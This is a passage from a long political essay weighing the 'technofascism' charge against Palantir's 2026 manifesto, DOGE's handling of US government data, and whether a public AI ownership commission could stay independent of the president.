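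The argument against transhumanism from its ancestry is weak, because anyone can choose flattering or damning ancestors. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later led Britain's Eugenics Society. But Globaia, in a simplified guide to the paper, dates the movement itself to the late 1980s. Technoprogressive Hub traces different roots, through the Enlightenment and Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik doctor who died in 1928 after exchanging blood with a student in the hope of rejuvenation.

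Judging political movements by their history would also condemn social democracy. Sweden passed its sterilisation law in 1934 under a Social Democratic government, and doctors sterilised about 63,000 people over the next four decades, many of them under pressure. Few people think this discredits Swedish pensions, but the history is still a warning to Hughes, because an elected government with a generous welfare state ran the programme, partly to reduce welfare spending.

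The charge of conspiracy theory is unfair, however, because Gebru and Torres rely on published statements and known donations, and they accept that many people who build AI don't share these beliefs. Contradictions between the movements also don't disprove that their members and donors overlap. Hughes and Sennesh are right that the label hides large political differences, since it groups a supporter of Medicare for All with Peter Thiel. And the difficulty of testing a general-purpose AI is just as serious with or without a link to eugenics.

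The charge hardly applies to ageing drugs or GLP-1s, which adults can take or refuse for themselves. It applies better to Hughes's 2002 proposal that national health insurance should help to make children cleverer. He would answer that parents would choose freely. That is a real difference from forced sterilisation, but free choices can still add up to strong selection. Denmark has offered every pregnant woman voluntary screening for Down's syndrome since 2004, and more than 95% of women who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy.

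Many people would defend each of those decisions and still worry about how society treats the few children with Down's syndrome who are born. Good schools and lifelong support would at least make it easier for parents to choose either way. A health service that paid for embryo screening would also have to decide which traits to screen for. If it included intelligence as well as fatal childhood diseases, the government would be deciding what makes a better child, whatever the parents then chose.

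## The charge of technofascism: Palantir's 2026 manifesto

Gebru and Torres accuse the people building AI of inheriting eugenics. Technoprogressives care more about a broader accusation, that part of the technology industry has turned fascist, because they make it themselves. Hughes put the fight against technofascism on his agenda in London in September 2026. Five months earlier, critics had applied the word to a manifesto from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and businesses.

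### What Palantir published

Over a weekend in April 2026, Palantir posted 22 numbered points on X. They summarise *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by the company's chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that the post had 32 million views within days.

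Karp and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" because it could not have succeeded without the country, and that its engineers must help defend the nation instead of making more apps. They think that military power this century will depend on software, that America's rivals will build AI weapons whatever Americans do, and that AI will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence. They want universal national service and would consider ending the all-volunteer army, so that everyone shares the risk of war. They would also rearm Germany and Japan, pay public servants more, and have technology companies help fight violent crime.

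The last two points caused most of the outrage. Karp and Zamiska write that some cultures have produced wonders while others have proved "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful". They then reject "a vacant and hollow pluralism" and complain that the West has avoided defining its national cultures for fifty years.

Cas Mudde, a Dutch political scientist who studies populism, called the post "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europe to stop doing business with the company, as DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports. Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, thinks nothing in it would look out of place in a modern Mussolini regime, but reads it mainly as a sales pitch from a company that wants to be the main weapons maker of the century. Palantir's shares then cost more than 230 times its yearly earnings per share. Profits would have to grow tenfold to bring that ratio down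 to a fairly ordinary 23 at the same share price, and large military contracts would help them grow.

In *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner calls several of the manifesto's points "perfectly anodyne", including the one about public servants' pay. He mostly agrees that American power has helped to prevent another world war, but he thinks the points about culture are crazy.

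Hughes's circle calls the manifesto techno-libertarian and authoritarian. "Authoritarian" is defensible, but "techno-libertarian" fits poorly. Libertarians oppose conscription and want a small state, whereas Karp and Zamiska call in their book for "a union of the state and the software industry" (quoted in the International Bar Association's *Palantir and the rule of law*).

Karp presents his position as realism about advancing rivals and says only technological strength can protect liberal freedoms from autocracies, according to Colombia One's *Palantir's Manifesto Sparks Global Outcry Over Its Authoritarian and Militaristic Bias*. He calls himself a Democrat, though he has said he would disown the party if its progressive wing took over. In August he claimed that Palantir had "Marxist overtones". Stanciuc (2026), in *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp*, replied that a serious Marxist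 analysis would have to start with Palantir, because it owns the infrastructure.

The argument about rivals has some force, since a democracy without modern weapons may not stay free. But it concerns foreign enemies, and the critics are at least as worried about what a government could do with Palantir's software at home. In a 2023 essay quoted in Fortune (2023), Karp urged Americans not to avoid "building sharp tools for fear they may be turned against us". The 22 points include no proposal for a court, inspector or legal limit that would prevent this.

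Technoprogressives agree with some of the manifesto. Khanna also says that technology companies owe the country for the public research they grew out of, and Hughes also wants engineers to work on large national projects. They disagree about how companies should repay the debt. *The Brains of the Firm; or a lack thereof?* (Collins, 2026), a point-by-point reply to the manifesto, accepts that Silicon Valley owes a debt but argues that it is owed to the taxpayers who funded the research, and that companies should repay it by releasing their tools to the public. Khanna wants them to repay it through taxes and jobs.

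### From Manchuria to Silicon Valley

The historian Janis Mimura gave "techno-fascism" a fairly precise meaning in *Planning for Empire* (2011), a study of Japanese officials in the 1930s and 1940s. After the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931 and set up a puppet state there, officials such as Nobusuke Kishi, who became prime minister in 1957, went to plan its industry. They thought elected politicians and profit-seeking owners were too short-sighted to run a modern economy, and wanted experts to coordinate the army, the ministries and new industrial companies under five-year plans. Nissan's founder moved his holding company to Manchuria to take part. The mines and factories used Chinese forced labour. Kishi later applied similar methods to Japan's war economy.

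In Mimura's account of Japan, the state directed industry. People who use the word "technofascism" today usually fear the opposite, that a few rich owners will direct the state. Palantir's "union" of state and software is closer to the Japanese case than most things now called technofascist, although Palantir seeks private profit, which Kishi's planners distrusted.

The word also had a third meaning before 2025. In the blog post *the slippery slope towards techno-fascism*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2015) connected it with surveillance. He quoted the law professor Frank Pasquale's warning that joining a protest might put someone in a facial recognition database permanently, a risk that doesn't depend on anyone being a billionaire or a nationalist.

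The current use of "technofascism" spread after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, which Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sundar Pichai attended. A Quebec newspaper published an article on "techno-fascism" within a week, and the *New Yorker* followed in February with "Techno-Fascism Comes to America". In March, *Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism* (2025), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, presented the alliance between Trump and technology executives as an attempt to "depoliticize" AI. If people believe that a technology is unstoppable, they stop asking who should control it. Technoprogressives have made this complaint about accelerationists for years without using the word "fascism".

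### Technology that resembles fascism

The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh makes the fullest philosophical case for the term in *Technofascism* (2026), an article in *AI & Society*. He starts from the classic theories of fascism, authoritarianism and totalitarianism and looks for similar features in digital technologies, in how companies and governments run them, and in the politics around them. He finds similarities in mechanisms of control, forms of organisation and ideology, and notes that these technologies are spreading while far-right politics grows in the West.

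In a passage reprinted by the blog post *Technofascism and Materialism Will March Arm-in-Arm* (2026), Coeckelbergh examines the ideology of technology leaders, who say that superintelligence is close and will transform humanity. They place it in a much longer story, in which trillions of people or digital minds spread across space. Musk and Sam Altman are the heroes of this story, which gives the public a reason to let their companies regulate themselves. People alive today seem unimportant beside the trillions to come, and may even become obsolete. Coeckelbergh concludes that such ideologies, like those of historical fascism, spread "a death cult and a leadership cult".

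His argument is weakest where it moves from a grand future to unregulated companies. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories, among others, support self-regulation, but Yudkowsky has campaigned for an international ban on building superintelligence, so belief in a vast future can also lead to very strict regulation. Longtermists usually count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live, while fascists put one nation above all others. Many other movements, including communism and several religions, have also had heroic leaders and promised a glorious future.

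His concern about control is more practical. The NATO Association of Canada similarly describes technofascism as a system that collects personal data and nudges people until algorithms replace much of their own judgement. This can be a real loss of freedom. But a shopping site that steers customers towards expensive shoes does so without invoking a nation or an enemy, or threatening violence. Calling this fascism would mean the word no longer distinguishes such a site from a police state.

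### The king as chief executive

In *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* (2026), Jonathan Durand Folco, who teaches at Saint Paul University in Ottawa, looks for fascism in the stated aims of particular people. Durand Folco thinks two ideologies hold Trump's coalition together. One is a populism that favours tariffs, traditional values and closed borders. The other, from Silicon Valley, is "neoreactionary accelerationism", which combines fast technological change with a rejection of democracy.

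He traces this second ideology to the British philosopher Nick Land, who left the University of Warwick in 1998, moved to Shanghai and later turned against equality and democracy. Land's 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" developed the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who had been blogging as Mencius Moldbug since 2007. Yarvin claims that universities and the press, which he calls "the Cathedral", really govern the United States by shaping what people think. He wants to replace democracy with a ruler who runs the country as a chief executive runs a company.

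One of the two ways Yarvin has proposed to get there is a "patchwork" of small states, each run as a business, whose residents could leave but not vote. Durand Folco sees a beginning of this in Starbase, Texas, where residents, most of them connected with Musk's company SpaceX, voted in May 2025 to turn the area around its launch site into a town. Starbase looks more like a company town than a sovereign state, since Texas and federal law still apply there.

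The other is the "butterfly revolution", which Yarvin described in 2022. Durand Folco lists its seven steps:

1. Campaign openly for autocracy.
2. Purge the civil service.
3. Ignore the courts.
4. Bring Congress under control.
5. Centralise the police.
6. Close the universities and traditional media.
7. Call supporters onto the streets.

Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel connects Yarvin to people with power. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". He has supported Yarvin financially and backed JD Vance, who has acknowledged Yarvin's influence.

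These connections are real, but they do not show that Yarvin's plan guided the government. Conservatives wanted to dismiss civil servants and cut funding for public broadcasting long before Yarvin began blogging, and the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 gave Trump's officials a far more detailed plan. Durand Folco says that his account is interpretive and does not rest on fieldwork. He also concludes that "the worst of all possible worlds" has arrived, which looks too strong after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Yarvin's fourth step has failed for now, since voters under a completed autocracy cannot usually put the opposition in control of the legislature.

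The theory also doesn't explain Palantir's manifesto very well. Yarvin would break the nation into competing businesses, while Karp wants a stronger nation with a common culture and a citizen army. Thiel's involvement in Palantir is a good reason to examine the company closely, but Karp's text draws more on Cold War nationalism than on Yarvin.

### Testing the manifesto against a definition

Christian Fuchs, a media theorist at Paderborn University, defines fascism more strictly in *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*. He identifies four features of right-wing authoritarianism: obedience to a leader, nationalism, a division of the world into friends and enemies, and a militant patriarchy that treats the soldier as the model citizen. In his account, fascism has all four and also uses organised terror to persecute and exterminate its enemies.

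Fuchs defines digital fascism as fascist thought, communication and cooperation that shape digital platforms and are shaped by them. For example, a user posts a lie about refugees, and the platform's algorithm promotes it because angry people keep reading. Other users learn that such posts attract attention and write more of them, while the platform earns advertising revenue. Some users may then organise an attack. Fuchs argues that digital capitalism supplies the money and incentives for this, and can become authoritarian without yet being fascist.

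Palantir's manifesto is nationalist and identifies foreign enemies, and its call for universal service comes close to making the soldier a model citizen. But it does not prescribe roles for women or call for obedience to a leader or the use of terror. By Fuchs's test, it is at most authoritarian. The test is harder to apply, however, because, according to Paderborn University's *New article by Christian Fuchs in the journal Philosophy and Social Criticism*, he describes the boundary between authoritarian digital capitalism and digital fascism as "porous".

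In 2004, the American historian Robert Paxton wrote one of the most widely used definitions of fascism. Fuchs quotes it in full, though he thinks it neglects the economy. The table divides the definition into eight parts and applies them to the 22 points.

| Paxton's feature | In the manifesto? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with decline, humiliation or victimhood | Present, in a mild form | Complains of trivial apps, weak allies and lost national culture |
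| Cults of unity, energy and purity | Disputed | Wants a common culture and ranks cultures, but does not mention race |
| A mass party of nationalist militants | Absent | A company wrote it, and it calls for no party |
| Uneasy collaboration with traditional elites | Disputed | Wants industry and the state to work together, but Palantir already belongs to the elite |
| Abandoning democratic liberties | Absent | Aims to help "free and democratic societies" prevail |
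| Redemptive violence without ethical or legal restraint | Disputed | Dismisses debate about AI weapons as "theatrical", but opposes celebrating an enemy's defeat |
| Internal cleansing | Absent | Names no group to remove |
| External expansion | Absent | Wants deterrence and stronger allies, and claims no territory |

One of the eight features is clearly present, three are disputable and four are absent. The manifesto is nationalist and militarist, and its remarks on culture are ugly, but calling it fascist on this evidence is an exaggeration.

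Mudde and Karpf could reply that the test is unfair. Paxton was defining the behaviour of a movement with a mass party, so no company's post on X could meet his definition. A company can also write politely about democracy while helping a government to abuse people. Palantir has worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) since 2011, and in 2025 it won a $30 million no-bid contract for a system that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Critics who see Trump's deportations as internal cleansing will judge Palantir by that contract, whatever its manifesto leaves out. This is reasonable, but it makes the charge depend on what the government does and how much Palantir helps, and hardly at all on the manifesto's 22 points.

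Paxton resisted calling Trump a fascist until January 2021. He changed his mind when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, because a crowd had used violence to try to overturn an election. His reasoning supports using the word for part of Trump's movement, but not for every company that sells to Trump's government, though some of those companies may be collaborators.

There is also an argument for using the word early. Mussolini and Hitler led openly violent mass parties before taking office, but they abolished democratic liberties only once they held power. Anyone who waits for all eight features before using the word may be too late to resist. But this is a reason to warn that something could become fascist, and anyone who gives that warning honestly has to say which features are still missing.

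### Other words for it

Many people dislike the technology billionaires as much as Hughes does but prefer another name for them. Alan Waring (2026), in *Palantir and the Techno-Oligarchs*, calls them "techno-oligarchs", and a columnist in the Mormon church-owned Deseret News (2026) calls Karp a "tech lord". In 2017 Paxton suggested "plutocracy", or rule by the rich, for Trump's first government. These words describe who has power without attributing an ideology to them. They also point to remedies that social democrats already support, such as wealth taxes and antitrust law.

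Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, wrote of the manifesto, "If Evil could tweet, this is what it would!" Yet his own theory, set out in a 2023 book, is "technofeudalism". He argues that companies such as Amazon now own markets more than they compete in them, and charge everyone else rent to trade there, as feudal lords charged peasants to use land. This may describe Amazon's treatment of small sellers, but it fits Palantir badly, because Palantir earns its money from contracts with governments and companies.

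"Neoreaction" suits Land and Yarvin better than "fascism" does. An essay quoted in Carrigan's *The lineaments of techno-fascism* (2016) points out that their economic model is closer to Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore than to Hitler's Germany. Land cares more about IQ than ethnicity and despises the white nationalists who make up much of his audience. Neoreactionaries would also rather people stay at home as satisfied customers than gather in crowds, as Mussolini wanted. But the essay also warns that if neoreaction ever became popular, its cruder followers might take it over.

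For surveillance and propaganda, *digital authoritarianism* or *techno-authoritarianism* is usually more accurate than *technofascism*. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) uses the terms to cover mass surveillance, predictive policing and control of information, in democracies as well as dictatorships. AI changes surveillance mainly by reducing the money and labour it requires. A secret police force that once needed thousands of people to listen to telephone calls can now use software to transcribe them and pick out the few worth reading. The analysis applies equally well to communist China and to an elected government in Europe, and critics can object to these practices without first settling whether either government is fascist.

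The artist Grégory Chatonsky, in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme / From Technofascism to Vectofascism*, argues that the spread of the term "technofascism" is itself a sign of its weakness as a concept, though he wants a better theory of fascism rather than a milder word. Floyd Webb (2026), in *Palantir*, rejects the manifesto in ten points but thinks that both its alarmed critics and its admirers overstate their case.

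Conservatives more often call the word a smear. Drezner mentions, with some irony, that the historian Niall Ferguson denies that the Trump administration's partnership with business is fascist. Many conservatives also consider the label dangerous. After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, prosecutors said one cartridge was engraved with the words "Hey fascist! Catch!" The engraving does not prove that political rhetoric caused the murder, and opponents of real fascists have to be able to name them. But calling somebody a fascist implies that ordinary politics may not be enough to stop them, so people should have strong evidence before they use the word.

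### What technoprogressives gain and lose

"Technofascism" suggests that private technology and state violence are combining. "Oligarchy" doesn't suggest this, since an oligarch may only want lower taxes. The term "technofascism" also lets Hughes present his quarrel with Thiel and Musk as part of a larger defence of democracy, which gives trade unionists and civil liberties groups a reason to join a movement they might otherwise dismiss as science fiction.

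The charge makes other alliances harder. Wood hopes to turn some opponents of change into allies, and a Palantir engineer who has doubts about the ICE contract is less likely to listen to someone who calls them a fascist. Such doubts do exist. In 2025, 13 former employees published a letter criticising the company's work for the Trump administration. In a 2024 interview, Paxton doubted that using the fascist label was politically helpful, even though by then he thought it accurate for Trump's movement.

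Technoprogressives have a more particular problem, because much of the literature on technofascism is also about them. Coeckelbergh includes transhumanists among the sources of the ideology. Durand Folco uses Gebru and Torres's list, which begins with transhumanism, and *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces today's techno-utopian authoritarians back to early transhumanism. Hughes cannot easily adopt these scholars' conclusion while calling part of their argument a conspiracy theory. He would do better to accuse named people of particular acts.

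Some progressives go further and regard AI itself as fascist, or close to it. In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, argues that systems that sort people by statistical prediction make it easy to exclude them without explanation, and so lend themselves to authoritarian and even fascist politics. Australia's Robodebt scheme gives his argument some support, although an elected government ran it and its arithmetic was too simple to count as AI. If the fault lies in the technology, however, Hughes's plan to make AI a public utility would only change who controls a fascist technology, and the sensible policy would be to stop building it.

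Hughes answers that democracies can redesign the same tools, which is convincing only for some of them. Ticino's translation software would be harmless under almost any government, and useful to the migrants whose papers it translates. A database that records every resident's movements would be dangerous even if a public body owned it and every party had voted for it, because the next government would inherit it. The word "technofascism" obscures this difference. A campaign against the database that did not call it fascist could also win over conservatives who distrust government surveillance. Most of them would never join a campaign against fascism that seemed to count them as fascists.

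## When the state itself is captured: DOGE and US government data

Americans give their government details of their earnings, illnesses and bank accounts to get pensions, tax refunds or jobs. The second Trump administration inherited these records in January 2025. Technoprogressives want the state to pay incomes, run advanced AI and own shares in AI companies, so they need an answer to what the administration did with the records.

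On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led until May. Despite its name, DOGE consisted of a White House technology office renamed the US DOGE Service, a temporary organisation inside it, and teams that Trump told federal agencies to form. His executive order required agency heads to give the Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The stated aims were to modernise technology and make government more efficient, and DOGE teams also looked for fraud. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had estimated that agencies made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 fiscal year.

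### The systems DOGE reached

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examines the Treasury systems that make most federal payments. One DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three of them. Staff also mistakenly gave this employee temporary power to change and delete data in one system, though GAO found no sign of any changes. A DOGE employee sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval, and the Treasury's security software did not stop the message. The Treasury had put in place five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked. David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, had left after resisting DOGE's demands.

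The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave DOGE agents broad access to its records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. Judge Denise Cote called some of the agents "notably young and inexperienced", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026). On 20 October 2026 she ruled that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act, on disclosing records and keeping them secure. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, quotes her finding that the evidence did not support the government's explanation that it wanted to modernise its systems.

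The Social Security Administration has Social Security numbers, bank details and medical histories for nearly everyone in the country. Career officials there resigned after a standoff with DOGE, and a new acting head let its team in. On 20 March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander ordered the agency to cut off the team's access to personal data. Government lawyers told her that the agency had complied and that the team's work was about fraud and waste. Ten months later they had to correct the record. Swift (2026), a letter from a lawyer for the unions suing the agency, attaches the government's admissions:

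- From 7 to 17 March 2025, team members shared data through Cloudflare, a commercial server that the agency had not approved. The agency cannot tell what they shared or whether it is still there.
- On 3 March a team member emailed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement, a locked file that probably contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The email also went to a senior DOGE adviser.
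- A team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency has seen no evidence that the group received Social Security data.
- On the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's order, a team member was still searching the agency's main database of Social Security numbers.

Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, had filed a whistleblower complaint in August 2025 alleging that DOGE had put a live copy of the same database in a cloud account without the usual security checks. The agency denied it. The government's admissions show that the agency had lost track of some of its data, but they concern a different server and so do not prove his claim. In March 2026 the unions told Hollander about a newer allegation, also unproven, that a DOGE employee had boasted of "God level" access to Social Security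 systems.

Daniel Berulis, an IT worker at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers, alleged that DOGE staff had demanded accounts that bypassed normal tracking and that they might have removed sensitive data. In a second report with the same title, GAO (2026) found that DOGE staff lent to the board did not use its systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. But Legis1 points out that Berulis said the worst misconduct occurred during a period that ended two days before the one GAO covered.

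The DOGE team has left Social Security. In the OPM case, the government says that DOGE agents can no longer see the records and that OPM found no evidence that anyone extracted them. However, five of the 16 agents in that case still worked in April 2026 for OPM, which broke the law by giving DOGE access, and Reuters had reported in November 2025 that the agency had taken over many of DOGE's functions. The unions want the court to order the deletion of any copies, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026), and Cote has yet to decide. In the Social Security case, Hollander has refused to cancel her order letting the unions investigate what DOGE did with the data.

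### From benefits to deportations

DOGE was part of a wider effort to combine federal records. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data with one another. In April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, agreed to help the immigration agency ICE find people it wanted to deport, and the acting head of the IRS decided to resign. ICE asked about some 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 addresses in August, before a judge suspended the arrangement in November as probably unlawful.

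In April 2025 Social Security added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its list of dead people, which can stop someone from working legally or using a bank. The health department gave DHS personal data on millions of people in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A judge blocked immigration officials from using the data, but from January 2026 allowed them to use basic details such as addresses.

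Palantir supplies some of the software for this work, including ICE's system for tracking deportations. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be correct, partly from health department data. Palantir also has contracts with the IRS and the health department, which made critics fear a single database of everyone in America. The company denies building one and says its customers control their own data. Even without a single database, the government can find a man who has moved by matching his name and date of birth in ICE's records to a Medicaid record with his new address.

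### Which safeguards would have worked

The programme's documents propose protections against abuses like these. Hughes wants privacy laws and algorithms that people can inspect and correct. Wood wants protection for whistleblowers and a very high burden of proof for any power that would be hard to reverse. Applied to personal data, Wood's rule would mean strict limits on copying, because nobody can reliably take back a copy.

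| What happened | Privacy law | Open algorithms | Protected whistleblowers | Strict limits on copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM opened its records to DOGE | A court found it illegal 21 months later | No effect | Little effect, since OPM's leaders approved it | Would have stopped bulk copying |
| Social Security data went to Cloudflare | Too slow | No effect | Little effect, since the agency did not know | Would have stopped it |
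| Treasury payment data left unencrypted | Staff ignored existing rules | No effect | Little effect, since it took one email | Would have stopped it |
| The IRS gave ICE addresses | Stopped later transfers | No effect | Little effect, since it was official policy | Would have required proof for each person |
| Software flags the wrong person | Weak | Could expose the errors | Could expose the errors | Little effect |

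The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from disclosing personal records without consent, but it lets an agency's own employees see records they need for their work. DOGE staff were often hired by an agency or loaned to it, so the government could argue that the data had never left the agency. Cote rejected this argument in the OPM case. But in a similar case about the labour and health departments and the consumer finance regulator, Judge John Bates refused to rule for either side because the two sides still disputed whether DOGE staff were agency employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*.

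The courts' slowness was a bigger problem. The unions sued OPM on 11 February 2025, but Cote did not block DOGE's access until 20 June, by which time its agents had had months to copy whatever they wanted. Hollander acted faster in the Social Security case, but DOGE's agents there had stopped using Cloudflare three days before her order. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended her later injunction with almost no explanation. The law professor Vladeck (2026) argues in his newsletter *Bonus 203* that the government's corrections have vindicated Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who had objected to giving DOGE "unfettered access" before the courts had decided whether it was entitled to any.

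In April 2026, the Fourth Circuit agreed with the unions only in part in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Judge Toby Heytens compared DOGE to a janitor whom a psychiatrist allows to read a patient's private journal. The patient suffers a real injury even if the janitor works in the same office and tells nobody. But the court cancelled the injunction, partly because the unions might later win damages or an order to destroy the data.

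Neither damages nor an order to destroy the data would help much here. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court limited damages under the Privacy Act to provable financial losses. Someone whose bank details spent ten days on an unapproved server probably can't prove such a loss, and taxpayers, not Musk, would pay any damages. An order to destroy the data is useful only if somebody knows where the copies are, and Hollander had already remarked that "the horse has left the barn". Congress could improve the law by letting people ask a court directly to block illegal access, instead of making them sue under a more general statute on agency decisions.

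Publishing algorithms would have made almost no difference to DOGE, whose worst known actions were opening, searching and copying files. Publishing them would matter more for automated matching. In 2025 DHS connected its citizenship-checking system to Social Security data, and Texas used the system to flag 2,724 registered voters as possible noncitizens. In Travis County, about a quarter of the people flagged had already shown proof of citizenship. If DHS had to publish error rates, officials would have less excuse for treating a match as proof that someone is not a citizen.

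Records of who opened which file would have been more useful against DOGE. Social Security knows about the searches of 24 March because its system recorded them, and GAO relied on similar logs at the Treasury. The unions alleged that OPM's systems let DOGE agents alter records of their own activity. Agencies should therefore send copies of these logs to a body the president does not control, such as a court or Congress.

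Wood's checklist on dw2 calls for "safe channels" for whistleblowers and protection against retaliation. Borges and Berulis did the public a service, but both spoke up after the events they described. The officials who receive such complaints are also vulnerable. In early 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies, and then the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints. Social Security sent its concerns about the voter agreement to that office.

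Strict limits on copying would have prevented the most harm. A system could let investigators examine records without exporting them, remove names unless a case requires them, and require a judge's approval before releasing the details of thousands of people. DOGE could still have searched for fraud, since Hollander's injunction allowed it to use anonymised data. But a president can order officials to switch the limits off. Wood expects powerful people to resist accountability, and asks for "enforceable constraints". The career officials who tried to protect the data in 2025 lost their jobs, which were their only leverage.

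### More for an authoritarian to seize

If a few dozen people could do this with old pension and personnel files, critics can reasonably question giving the federal government an AI laboratory too. A president could slant a public chatbot, read what people ask it, or give public computing power to his friends and deny it to universities that annoyed him.

Digital identity raises the same problem. In *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (2026), the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal opposes laws that make websites check people's ages. The checks require an identity document or a face scan, companies may sell the information to data brokers, and government agencies can buy from brokers what they would otherwise need a subpoena to get. She could imagine a debate about age checks under a government that protected people's rights, but not under the current one.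 Her argument matters to technoprogressives because online voting, and consultations that keep out fake participants, also need a way to verify who is taking part.

Universal programmes such as a basic income give a hostile government less personal data to search than targeted benefits do. A universal payment needs a name, proof of residence and a bank account. A benefit for the poor also needs a record of earnings, savings and household members, and a benefit for the sick needs medical files. But universal programmes also make more people dependent on the government. A government that can list a living immigrant as dead could stop a critic's basic income in the same way, so the law would have to keep payments going until an independent court had heard an appeal.

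### Could the Sanders commission be independent?

Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's AI shares, and the president could dismiss its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance". Eleven days after Sanders proposed the bill, the Supreme Court ruled on nearly identical wording in the law governing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

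Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025 without accusing them of any of these things. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that he could. They held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them. The Court overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissions for decades.

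Sanders's lawyers could argue that his commission would be different because it would mainly vote shares, as any investor does. The Court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, in a narrow ruling on the same day, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a proper chance to contest her dismissal.

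They would probably lose. The Court tied the possible exception for the Federal Reserve to the first national banks of the 1790s and 1810s, and an AI fund has no similar precedent. The closest may be the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt, but the Court said the president could dismiss its members at will. Sanders would also put his commission inside the Treasury, which makes it look like part of the executive branch.

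A defeat in court would probably not abolish the fund. When the Court finds this kind of flaw, it usually removes the protection against dismissal and leaves the rest of the law in force. The president could then replace commissioners until they voted as he wished. With half the votes in every large AI company, he would need only one friendly private shareholder to win. The bill's limit of four commissioners from one party might not stop him, since he could leave the other three seats empty.

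Chief Justice John Roberts makes a serious argument against commissions that are independent of the president. He says that they tend to become more obedient to Congress, and that voters should know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Putting seven commissioners whom nobody could dismiss in charge of AI would be an odd way to bring it under democratic control. But voters can punish a president only every four years, and a president who influenced what chatbots told people could make even that harder.

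The ruling may apply beyond commissions. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the laws that protect ordinary civil servants from arbitrary dismissal. If courts apply the ruling to civil servants, an official who refuses to open a database will be easier to remove.

Sanders could redesign the fund so that the commission's votes would be suspended if a court ever struck down its members' protection. The public would still receive the dividends. Alternatively, Congress could give the shares to the states. If they were divided by population, California would have about 5.7% of the votes in each company and the president would have none. The states would find it harder to agree on slowing down a dangerous model, but no single election could give one person control of all their votes.

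### Private owners and divided power

Maréchal answers the general objection by arguing that the technology's present owners are no safer. She names Musk, Altman, Thiel, Andreessen and others as enthusiastic supporters of Trump's authoritarian project, and says they became rich because governments failed to tax and regulate them. Musk is the best evidence for her case, since he ran several AI and technology companies while leading DOGE. Agencies that can buy personal data from brokers also benefit greatly from leaving it in private hands.

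This shows that private ownership offers little protection, but it doesn't show that public ownership offers more. A private company can at least refuse a government's request. Maréchal credits Amodei with ruling out "killer robots or domestic mass surveillance", though she thinks this is a low bar. If the president's commissioners held half of Anthropic's votes, they could make that limit much harder to keep, and public ownership would then remove one of the few obstacles to an authoritarian.

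Dividing power among many institutions is a stronger reply, and Wood includes it among his principles. The fight over voter records shows that it can work. States keep the lists of registered voters, and many refused when the Justice Department demanded full copies in 2025. Early in 2026, federal judges dismissed the department's lawsuits against California and Oregon. With Medicaid, however, the states had already sent their patients' records to Washington, so they could no longer refuse to hand them over, and one federal department could give them to another.

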